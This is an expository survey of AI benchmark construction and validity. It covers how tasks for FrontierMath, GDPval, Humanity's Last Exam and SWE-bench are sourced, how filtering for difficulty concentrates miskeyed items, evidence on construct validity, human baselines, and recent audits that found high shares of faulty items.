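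Epoch AI also commissioned experts for FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems that typically take specialists hours or days (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). The problems had to be unpublished, with answers that a program can check, such as a large integer or a matrix. They also had to be "guessproof", meaning that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for errors, ambiguity and difficulty. From second reviews of a random sample, Epoch estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors, but this estimate later turned out to be far too low.

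The requirement for a checkable answer also limits what FrontierMath can test. Mathematicians spend much of their time writing proofs, but a program that compares two numbers cannot check whether the argument behind an answer is sound.

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to cover paid work more broadly. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within these, they picked 44 occupations that consist mainly of digital work and pay the most in total wages. They then recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. These recruits based tasks on their actual work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck from a set of files. The 1,320 tasks each went through at least three human reviews, with an average of five.

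Grading also takes a lot of expert time, because the work has no single correct answer. For the 220 public tasks, professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. OpenAI used nine comparisons per task for each model, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Testing one model could take about 2,000 hours.

Patwardhan and colleagues say the tasks are still tidier than real jobs. The prompt supplies all the context, whereas an employee often has to find out what a client wants. They also left out tasks that require proprietary software, communication with other people or extensive tacit knowledge. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from the company Snorkel AI, covering 36 more occupations. Experts would need a median of 4 hours for the added tasks, compared with 2.34 hours for GDPval's public tasks.

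Builders can also combine commissioned tasks with real code. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes DeepSWE, a set of 113 new programming tasks in 91 open-source projects. The reference solutions are also new and were never added to the projects, so models cannot find them in the projects' public history.

### Open calls, prizes and bounties

A benchmark builder who needs questions in a hundred subjects may not know whom to hire, but can invite submissions instead. Researchers assembled BIG-Bench, an early example, in public on GitHub. Its 204 tasks come from more than 400 authors and vary widely in quality and format.

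Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised, offered a prize pool of $500,000 for questions, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Everyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed.

Contributors first had to try their question on several frontier models. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. About 13,000 questions passed this step, from over 70,000 attempts. People with graduate degrees then reviewed them and suggested improvements, and the organisers and other reviewers made the final selection. The public benchmark has 2,500 questions.

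Prizes attract many experts quickly, but they reward people for writing questions that the models get wrong. A contributor whose question is too easy can keep rewording it until the models fail, which may make it ambiguous. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, and many graduate-level solutions take much longer to check. After the release, the organisers offered bounties for reports of errors and had students solve a sample of the questions.

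METR has offered outsiders bounties for contributing tasks to its suite. It also needs people to attempt the tasks, because its time-horizon estimates depend on how long humans take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) drew on about 460 attempts by professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They worked in the same environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating.

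METR based its task times on 286 successful attempts and estimated the times for tasks nobody had completed. Leaving out failures probably makes some hard tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional, because the people who would take longest are the most likely to give up.

### Why filtering for difficulty concentrates errors

Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro both drop questions that current models can solve, to leave room for progress. But this filter can keep faulty questions along with hard ones. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question stays in.

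Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong answer in the key. Models match the key on 80% of the other 950 questions and on none of those 50. A filter that removes the questions models get right then removes 760 correctly keyed questions and leaves 190, along with all 50 miskeyed ones. The miskeyed share rises from 5% to about 21% (50 of 240).

More generally, if a share w of submissions has a wrong key and models solve a share s of the sound ones, the share of wrong questions after filtering is:

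w / [w + (1 − w)(1 − s)]

The problem gets worse as models improve. If they solved 95% of the sound questions instead of 80%, wrong questions would make up about 51% of those remaining. Careful review after filtering can greatly reduce this share. In the original example, removing 35 of the 50 wrong questions would lower it from 21% to about 7%.

GPQA's Diamond subset also consists of hard questions, but it includes only those for which both experts chose the answer in the key. Two experts working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake as the question's author. The same rule makes the experts' scores on Diamond a poor human baseline, because it excludes the questions they got wrong.

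Filtering also puts the models used as filters at a disadvantage. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, partly because the organisers had excluded most of the questions it could answer. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design and warn against reading much into small changes near zero. A later model might score higher simply because it wasn't used to filter the questions.

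### Generated puzzles

Software can produce puzzles together with their answers. To test logic, for example, a program can write a random expression such as "not (true and false) or false" and evaluate it to get the answer key, "true". BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, includes such expressions as well as multi-step arithmetic. These items cost almost nothing, and a builder can generate new ones for every test. Filtering for difficulty does less harm here, because wrong keys are rare unless the program has a bug.

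The main weakness of puzzles is that they are artificial and may have shortcuts. About 35% of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses is right half the time. Models can also solve some tasks without the intended reasoning. After models scored almost perfectly on the set, researchers replaced every task with a harder one of the same type. They tried the new tasks on two models and reworked the ones that the models solved easily.

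Builders can generate more realistic tasks from existing software. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to recreate a program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation and run the original program on any input. The original also serves as the answer key, and the builders can make the task harder by choosing a larger program. Tom Adamczewski, who led the engineering, said that models had saturated many of the early tasks before the release. He also pointed out that these tasks specify exactly what the program must do, which few programming jobs do.

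### Unsolved research problems

Once models match the experts who write the questions, benchmark builders can turn to unsolved problems. For Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, mathematicians submit problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. For example, it may be very hard to find an object with certain properties but easy to verify that a given object has them.

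Each contributor writes the program that checks solutions to their problem, and Burnham reviews every submission. He said the hardest part was finding suitable problems, because few are unsolved, interesting and easy to check by computer. FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, also uses unsolved problems.

A model cannot have memorised the solution to an unsolved problem, although the solution may leak once somebody publishes it. The main risk is that an error in the checking program might let it accept a trivial answer that its author did not foresee. Low scores are also hard to interpret. If a model solves none of the problems, they may be just beyond its ability or far beyond it, and some may have no solution. Epoch AI therefore treats each problem as a case study and puts less weight on overall accuracy.

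### Who pays for the tasks and who owns them

Expert-written tasks cost so much that benchmark builders often need a sponsor, and AI developers have the most money and the most reason to fund benchmarks. This creates a conflict of interest, and FrontierMath is the best-known example.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. OpenAI has access to the statements and solutions, except for 50 held-out problems for which it receives only the statements. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

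Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before presenting its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians had contributed without knowing that OpenAI was involved. Epoch admits that the contract did not forbid telling them an AI company was paying, and that it should have been more open. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

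Critics were mainly concerned about o3's score on FrontierMath. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, calls the result "somewhat controversial" because OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see almost all of it. Epoch and OpenAI replied that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems.

Outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept a verbal agreement. Even if OpenAI kept its agreement, access to the problems could have helped it. A developer that can see the problems knows which areas of mathematics its model should improve in, and can choose the version of the model that scores best on the problems. Competitors without access can't do either. This doesn't show that OpenAI misused the problems, but its access makes o3's score weaker evidence than the same score from a company that had never seen them.

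The held-out set is a partial remedy. Epoch was still finalising the set when it published the clarification, after OpenAI had announced o3's result. The set is also small, so a model that scores about 25% on the other 250 problems would have to score roughly 13 percentage points higher or lower on the 50 held-out ones for the difference to be statistically significant. A developer with the problem statements could also, in principle, pay mathematicians to solve them.

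Epoch can be stricter with a company that doesn't own the problems. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a test of a Google system on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers could see neither the problems nor the system's work on them. This keeps the problems hidden from the developer being tested, but it cannot remove an advantage that another developer already has.

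### The sources compared

| Route | Cost | Realism | Leak risk | Usual defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused exams (MMLU) | Very low | Low, because the questions are short and have one agreed answer | Very high for old exams, low for new ones | Mistakes in the original key or in copying it |
| Code repositories (SWE-bench family) | Low per task with automation, high with expert review | High, though only for software that has tests and is easy to install | High for public projects, lower for private code | Vague descriptions, and tests that reject valid fixes |
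| Commissioned experts (GPQA, FrontierMath, GDPval) | High, and very high if experts also grade the work | From low for multiple-choice questions to high for work samples | Low at first, but depends on who has access | Errors that reviewers miss, and tasks tidier than real work |
| Open calls (Humanity's Last Exam) | Moderate for collecting tasks, high for checking them | Usually low for exam questions, higher for METR's software tasks | High for public questions, lower for a held-out set | Wrong or ambiguous items, which filtering for difficulty concentrates |
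| Generated puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | Very low per item | Low, but higher for tasks based on real programs | Low if builders generate new items for each test | Shortcuts, and program bugs that affect many items |
| Unsolved problems (FrontierMath: Open Problems) | High, because suitable problems are rare | High for a narrow part of research | Very low until someone publishes a solution | Faulty checking programs, and low scores that are hard to interpret |

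## Does a benchmark measure the capability it names?

A benchmark can have realistic tasks and a correct answer key and still measure something other than its name suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) discusses BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A model that picks John may be biased, but it may also just be bad at noticing that information is missing. BBQ scores can therefore rise because models reason better, without any change in bias.

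### Evidence for construct validity

To check whether a mathematics benchmark measures mathematical ability, evaluators can first read the items to see whether they cover everything in the definition of that ability. They can also compare scores across tests. A model that scores higher than other models on MATH, a set of competition problems, should also score higher on FrontierMath. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity. Discriminant validity means that scores agree less with scores on tests of other capabilities. If MATH scores tracked scores on a history quiz as closely as they tracked FrontierMath scores, evaluators would have no reason to attribute them to mathematical ability in particular.

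Finally, scores should predict outcomes outside the test, such as how many mistakes an accountant finds in tax returns that the model prepared.

Each kind of evidence can mislead evaluators who rely on it alone. For example, scores on two mathematics tests may agree because both tests leaked into the same training data, and a test with excellent coverage may have a faulty grader.

### What benchmark papers report

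To find out how often researchers provide such evidence, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six machine-learning and language-processing conferences, published up to 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini then screened out articles that were off topic, reported no benchmark results or needed audio or video, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts reviewed these by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

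A reviewer then answered a fixed list of questions about each article, covering how its authors defined the construct, chose the items, scored the responses and interpreted the results. A second reviewer did the same for a random sample of 46 articles. Their agreement averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of these definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 17.1% of the benchmarks included items drawn at random from a defined range of tasks, and another 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the articles, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

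These figures show what researchers wrote down and don't measure how valid their benchmarks are. A benchmark without a written definition may still have good items. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations and applied them to GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
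| Define the phenomenon | The definition is clear, but the problems mix reading comprehension with logical reasoning, and nobody measured these separately. |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Arithmetic slips can lower scores. The creators gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark. |
| Use a representative set of tasks | The question writers worked from varied prompts, and people checked the results. Reworded versions of the questions would help. |
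| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The creators wrote the questions from scratch. |
| Prepare for contamination | It needs a held-out set and a "canary string", a unique text that helps developers find and remove test items from training data. |
| Compare models statistically | The creators reported several runs with standard deviations. |
| Analyse errors | They did not, though other researchers later did. |
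| Justify construct validity | They explained how GSM8K improves on earlier sets, but not how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general. |

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about citing it as evidence of logical reasoning.

### Do tests of the same capability agree?

Only about a third of the articles in the review compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar. Desai and colleagues made such comparisons by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal, according to how its creators described it.

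Four benchmarks were dropped because of saturation and four because the scores depended too much on the answer format. bAbI was in the second group. Its prompt asks for a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 items require a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 of the models scored zero on those items.

The researchers calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ranked the models. If the capability labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark. But except for summarisation, benchmarks with different labels often agreed as closely as benchmarks with the same label.

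Desai and colleagues then looked at individual responses, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The chance that model j gets item i right depends on the model's ability θⱼ and the item's difficulty bᵢ:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used both versions to predict responses they had set aside. If the two benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should give better predictions. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the formula gives a correct response a higher probability than an incorrect one.

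When they paired a reasoning benchmark with a knowledge benchmark, separate abilities raised the AUC by an average of only 0.011, less than the 0.016 they found for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a difference where there is one. Refusal benchmarks test whether models turn down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether they accept harmless ones that look suspicious. For pairs of these, the gain was 0.062.

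The rankings also depended on the test's format, which was multiple choice, free text that had to match the key exactly, or free text graded by a language model. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a label (the regression coefficients were 0.275 and 0.138). Agreement between two multiple-choice tests is therefore weak evidence that both measure the same capability. Agreement between a multiple-choice test and one that asks for written answers would be more convincing.

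The BBQ results fit the example of Maria and John. BBQ's accuracy rankings correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and the average difference in correlation was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

Poor agreement between tests doesn't always mean that one of them is bad. Bias, for example, may be several different things, so two sound tests of it could disagree because they measure different ones. Close agreement is also hard to interpret, because different traits can increase together, as shoe size and vocabulary do among children aged 4 to 16. The open models in the study range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models tend to do better at everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, so reasoning and knowledge might be distinct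 capabilities that developers happen to improve at the same time.

### Separating capability from model size

In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns tried to remove the effect of model size on how closely results on different tasks agree. He used public results for 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between two tasks' rankings of the models was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after he adjusted for size, so size explained only part of the agreement.

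Kearns built on a formula that psychologists use to infer traits from test scores:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores and f is its unobserved capabilities. L describes how strongly each score depends on each capability, and the error term e covers whatever is peculiar to one task, such as confusing instructions. Researchers estimate the capabilities from the correlations among the scores. With language models, they may mistake model size for a capability, because size raises most scores at once.

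He therefore made each capability depend on the number of parameters, n:

f = w log n + ε

The weights w describe how fast each capability grows with size, and ε accounts for differences between models of the same size. In the combined "structured capabilities model", size affects scores only through the capabilities, and measurement error has its own term.

Kearns also transformed the scores, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and even a model that guesses gets some multiple-choice questions right. If B is a model's accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing, the transformed score is log[(B − c)/(1 − B)], apart from scaling. On this scale, a rise from 94% to 99% is larger than a rise from 60% to 65%.

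Without either change, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. With both, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns associates these three with simple counting and parsing, an intuitive grasp of meaning (such as detecting sarcasm), and keeping track of many steps. He concludes that the original single factor was a proxy for model size.

His results support this only in part. When he transformed the scores but left size out, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, rather than the adjustment for size. All three factors in the full model still correlate with size. Including size improved two measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity, although the fit itself got slightly worse.

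Kearns then tested whether his capability estimates could predict scores on a task he had left out. He estimated capabilities from the other 18 tasks, used the lowest 80% of scores on the left-out task to learn how its scores depended on those capabilities, and predicted the top 20%. The mean squared error averaged 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that ignores measurement error and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone.

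The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task, so it is still unclear whether the new method is better. Both methods did much better than size alone, which is more informative because it suggests that scores on some tasks contain information about others that size does not.

The method would be difficult to apply to frontier models because their developers rarely publish parameter counts. Kearns also used only multiple-choice tasks from one benchmark, so he could not check whether the capabilities he identified carry over to written answers or professional work.

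### Would professionals accept the work?

Correlations between test scores can't show whether a model's output is useful to the people who would receive it. SWE-bench Verified is a good place to check, because its tasks come from real software projects with maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to merge. Maintainers read a proposed fix before accepting it, whereas the benchmark only runs automated tests.

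METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 fixes by five AI models. The maintainers accepted each fix or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. METR did not tell them which fixes came from people.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes, even though each had already been merged. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI models by 0.68, so a model whose fixes passed review 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that pass the tests.

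How much this gap matters depends on the claim. Some fixes did not solve the reported problem or broke other code, which counts even against the claim that a model can fix bugs. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions, which counts only against the claim that a model produces code ready to merge. METR also tried a more lenient standard, passing any fix that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The results were similar, so fussiness about final details probably doesn't explain the gap.

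The review differed from normal practice in ways that could have affected the results in either direction. Maintainers did not have their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human fixes, but METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI models. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the benchmark's tests. In a small check of such failures, maintainers would have accepted a fix for only one of 27 issues.

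METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might have solved many of the style problems. The study covers only models released up to late 2025, so the gap may be different for current ones.

### What a human baseline must report

METR's human fixes were good enough to merge, but not all of them were accepted. Without that baseline, a reader would naturally compare a model's acceptance rate with 100%. Only 32.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a human baseline.

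The statement "experts score 70%" is not much help on its own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists the details that should accompany it. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should give summary statistics for the human results, and explain why if they used different statistics for the model. They should also describe the test conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences from the AI test.

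Each of these details can change the conclusion. Suppose five experts average 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between them. The 95% confidence interval for the average expert runs from about 51% to 89%, so a model that scores 80% has not clearly beaten them. If the experts had an hour and no internet access while the model could search the web all day, the comparison mainly reflects the difference in conditions. Recruiting chemistry graduates to answer virology questions would also distort the comparison.

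METR's baseline has some of these problems. It includes only 47 human fixes, so the 95% confidence interval for their 68% acceptance rate is roughly 55% to 81%. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% could then have an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%, even before allowing for uncertainty in its own rate. METR's published intervals leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. METR also warns against treating the results as a fair comparison between people and AI, because the human fixes may already have benefited from reviewers' comments.

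A human baseline is sometimes impractical, for example when very few people could attempt the task. Under STREAM, developers should then explain why they have none and give another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or an expert prediction. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. The developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

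### When a narrow test is enough

Many users of benchmarks do not need to know exactly what a score measures. A company choosing a model to answer customers' emails might be satisfied with a set of logic puzzles if the models that solve more puzzles also write better emails. METR similarly concedes, in discussing its own findings, that benchmarks are still informative and that people can use them to compare models.

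This is a reasonable defence of narrow tests, but it needs its own evidence. The company would have to measure the outcome separately, for instance by having staff rate the emails without knowing which model wrote them. It would also have to compare enough models, because with only three, the puzzles and the ratings would produce the same order by chance one time in six. With five, the chance falls to one in 120, though versions of the same model are not really independent. The puzzles should also predict the outcome better than simpler measures, such as a model's size or release date.

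METR's data give some reason to doubt that a coding benchmark measures coding ability. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the study's 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 passed on 60. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, a difference the test results don't show.

Using a score to predict an outcome is harder than using it to rank models, because the relationship between score and outcome has to stay the same. METR found that about half of passing fixes were good enough to merge, but that share would fall for later models if their benchmark scores improved faster than the quality of their code. METR found some sign of this, with adjusted acceptance rates rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the standard error was 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that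 were the best available at release. In one of the three projects, the trend went the other way.

Developers can also weaken the relationship between a benchmark score and performance on the intended task by working to raise the score. Bean and colleagues point out that researchers tend to adopt techniques that suit a benchmark's particular tasks once it becomes popular. If logic puzzles became the standard way to choose a model for customer service, developers would have an incentive to train on them, whether or not this improved the models' emails to customers. A company that relies on the puzzles would therefore need to check from time to time whether new models' puzzle scores still predict the quality of their emails.

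The outcome also has to match the decision. Whether maintainers accept a model's code is a sensible outcome for someone who wants help with open-source software. For someone worried about biological weapons, a more relevant outcome is whether novices get further in a laboratory with a model's help than without it.

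## How many test items are wrong, and how are the errors found?

Between February and July 2026, auditors reported faults in at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, about 30% of those in SWE-Bench Pro and 42% of the problems in FrontierMath. Experts had reviewed items in all three benchmarks before release. An item is faulty if a correct solution can fail it or a wrong one can pass. The first kind of fault lowers scores and the second raises them, so an error rate alone doesn't show how far a score is off or in which direction.

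### What a faulty item looks like

In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI calls a test too narrow if it requires a particular implementation that the task description doesn't mention. One example is from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which state what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A model that fixes the diagrams with a differently named function fails with an import error before any test has run.

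A test is too wide if it checks for things the description didn't ask for. OpenAI's example is the SymPy task with three bugs, only one of which is in the description. In that bug, a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p) misses the solution x = 0. The original change also extended the function to composite moduli. Models often added the missing solution correctly but failed the tests for the other changes.

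For its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI renamed these categories and added two more. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists four defects:

- Overly strict tests (formerly "narrow") enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts (formerly "wide" tests) leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably infer.
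- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

Only the last of these makes a benchmark easier. For example, a task might ask for a booking site that accepts dates in two formats, while the tests check only one.

Some faults depend on the evaluator's computer setup. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems. For instance, some of these tasks have tests that need network access, which Epoch blocks to prevent cheating.

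Mathematics benchmarks have other defects. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) revises Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level mathematics problems. One problem requires the perimeter of "the figure shown", but the dataset contains no figure. GPT-5 responded with a request for the figure, and the grader marked the response wrong. Other problems require a proof, but the answer key contains only a phrase such as "Yes, proven". Some problems gave partial credit for a good estimate in the original contests. GPT-5 produced an estimate that would have earned 18.44 points out of 20, but the grader marked it wrong because it accepted only the exact number.

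A small wording mistake can also turn a problem into a different one. One of FrontierMath's few public problems had such a mistake. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, several models had been correctly answering the problem as written, but their answer didn't match the key.

### What the auditors did and found

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they flagged.

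The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Of these, 49 had tests that were too narrow, 26 had tests that were too wide, and 7 had other problems. All 82 had passed a review by three engineers in 2024.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. Tasks that reject correct work are hard to pass, so they are overrepresented among the tasks a model fails. If all 362 unaudited tasks were sound, the error rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4% (82 of 500). Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

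OpenAI checked the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro differently. An automated filter first used each task's instructions, tests and model attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways.

In one review, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell real gaps in a task's description from ambiguities that a programmer could resolve by reading the code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

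In the other review, five software engineers examined each task and formed a view from the description, tests and reference solution before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew the advice it had given only months earlier that developers should switch to SWE-Bench Pro.

Estimates of FrontierMath's error rate rose more sharply. The first was about 1 in 20, which Epoch AI compared to ImageNet's error rate. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI estimated a rate of 7% for the original release. In January 2026, it fixed two problems in Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part, and adjusted the affected models' scores.

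The first sign of a much higher rate came in May 2026, when Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch said it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, it released a second version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%.

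The error rate was similar at both levels of difficulty. Epoch corrected 123 and removed 5 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, or 43%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 removed out of 50, or 38%. The documentation for Epoch's composite index gives the Tier 4 rate as 40%, which may be based on only the 48 private problems, since 19 out of 48 is 39.6%.

Ballon and colleagues had a mathematician with PhD-level training read all of Omni-MATH twice, without an automated filter, to check whether each problem could be solved from the information given and whether a grader could verify the answer. The team edited 647 problems (14.6%), but many of these edits only repaired formatting, so 14.6% is not an error rate. They also tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for grading against an exact answer, including 115 that require a proof, 61 that originally came with an image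 and 54 that require an estimate.

FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam have answers that conflict with published literature. Such a conflict is weaker evidence of an error than a failed calculation, because published papers can disagree or be wrong.

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | Faults found | Share of the benchmark |
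|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 286 tasks that a filter flagged | 200 (agents and a researcher) or 249 (engineers) | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | 147 | 42% |
| Omni-MATH | All 4,428 problems, but not systematically for wrong keys | 247 unsuitable for exact-answer grading | 5.6% |
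| Humanity's Last Exam | Text-only chemistry and biology questions | Answers that conflict with published literature | About 29% of those questions |

The teams counted different things as faults, and some searched more thoroughly than others, so the percentages in the table can't be used to rank the benchmarks by quality. Omni-MATH's low figure, for instance, mostly leaves out wrong answers in the answer key.

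### What faulty items do to a score

If e is the share of broken items, then:

observed score = (1 − e) × score on sound items + e × score on broken items

For SWE-bench Verified, e = 0.164, so a model that solved every sound task but failed all the broken ones would score 83.6%. When OpenAI published its audit, the best reported score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. A model that scored 80.9% without passing any broken task would already have solved about 97% of the sound ones. This may be why progress had slowed: most of the remaining tasks would have been broken, rather than too hard for the models.

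Models do pass some broken tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with help from memorized details of the projects. If a model with a score of 80.9% had passed 31 of the 82 broken tasks, it would have solved about 89% of the sound ones. The same score could therefore come from a model that solves nearly all the sound tasks or one that fails about one in nine of them.

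FrontierMath can be used to test the formula because GPT-5.5 Pro has scores from before and after the correction. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 52.4% on Tiers 1–3 and 39.6% on Tier 4 of the old version. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from a consultancy that sells model evaluations, quotes 87.7% and 78.0% for the new version from a secondary leaderboard.

In Tiers 1–3, 128 of the 300 problems were broken, so e was 0.427. If GPT-5.5 Pro failed all of them, its original score of 52.4% means it scored 0.524/0.573, or 91%, on the sound problems. If the corrected problems are about as hard as the others, its new score should also be about 91%, which is close to the reported 87.7%. The two figures would match if the model had passed 5% of the broken problems, which is plausible because an error in the wording won't always change the answer.

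The formula fits Tier 4 less well. With e = 0.38, the old score of 39.6% implies a score of 64% on the sound problems, well below the reported 78.0%. Even if the model had solved all 12 corrected problems, its new score would be only about 74%. Tier 4 is so small that chance could explain the gap. The old score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, or 11 after dividing by 0.62, and the new score has a margin of 6.5. The two runs may also have used different settings.

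Digital Applied attributes a similar jump in the standard GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score mostly to the corrections. The calculation for GPT-5.5 Pro only partly supports this, since the errors account for about 24 points of its 38-point gain.

These errors also distorted conclusions about what was left to solve. In its analysis of GPT-5 and other models, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of FrontierMath's problems, however often they tried. Epoch believed then that only 7% of the problems were faulty, so the other unsolved problems seemed too hard for the models. Many of them probably had wrong answers in the key, so nobody could have got them right.

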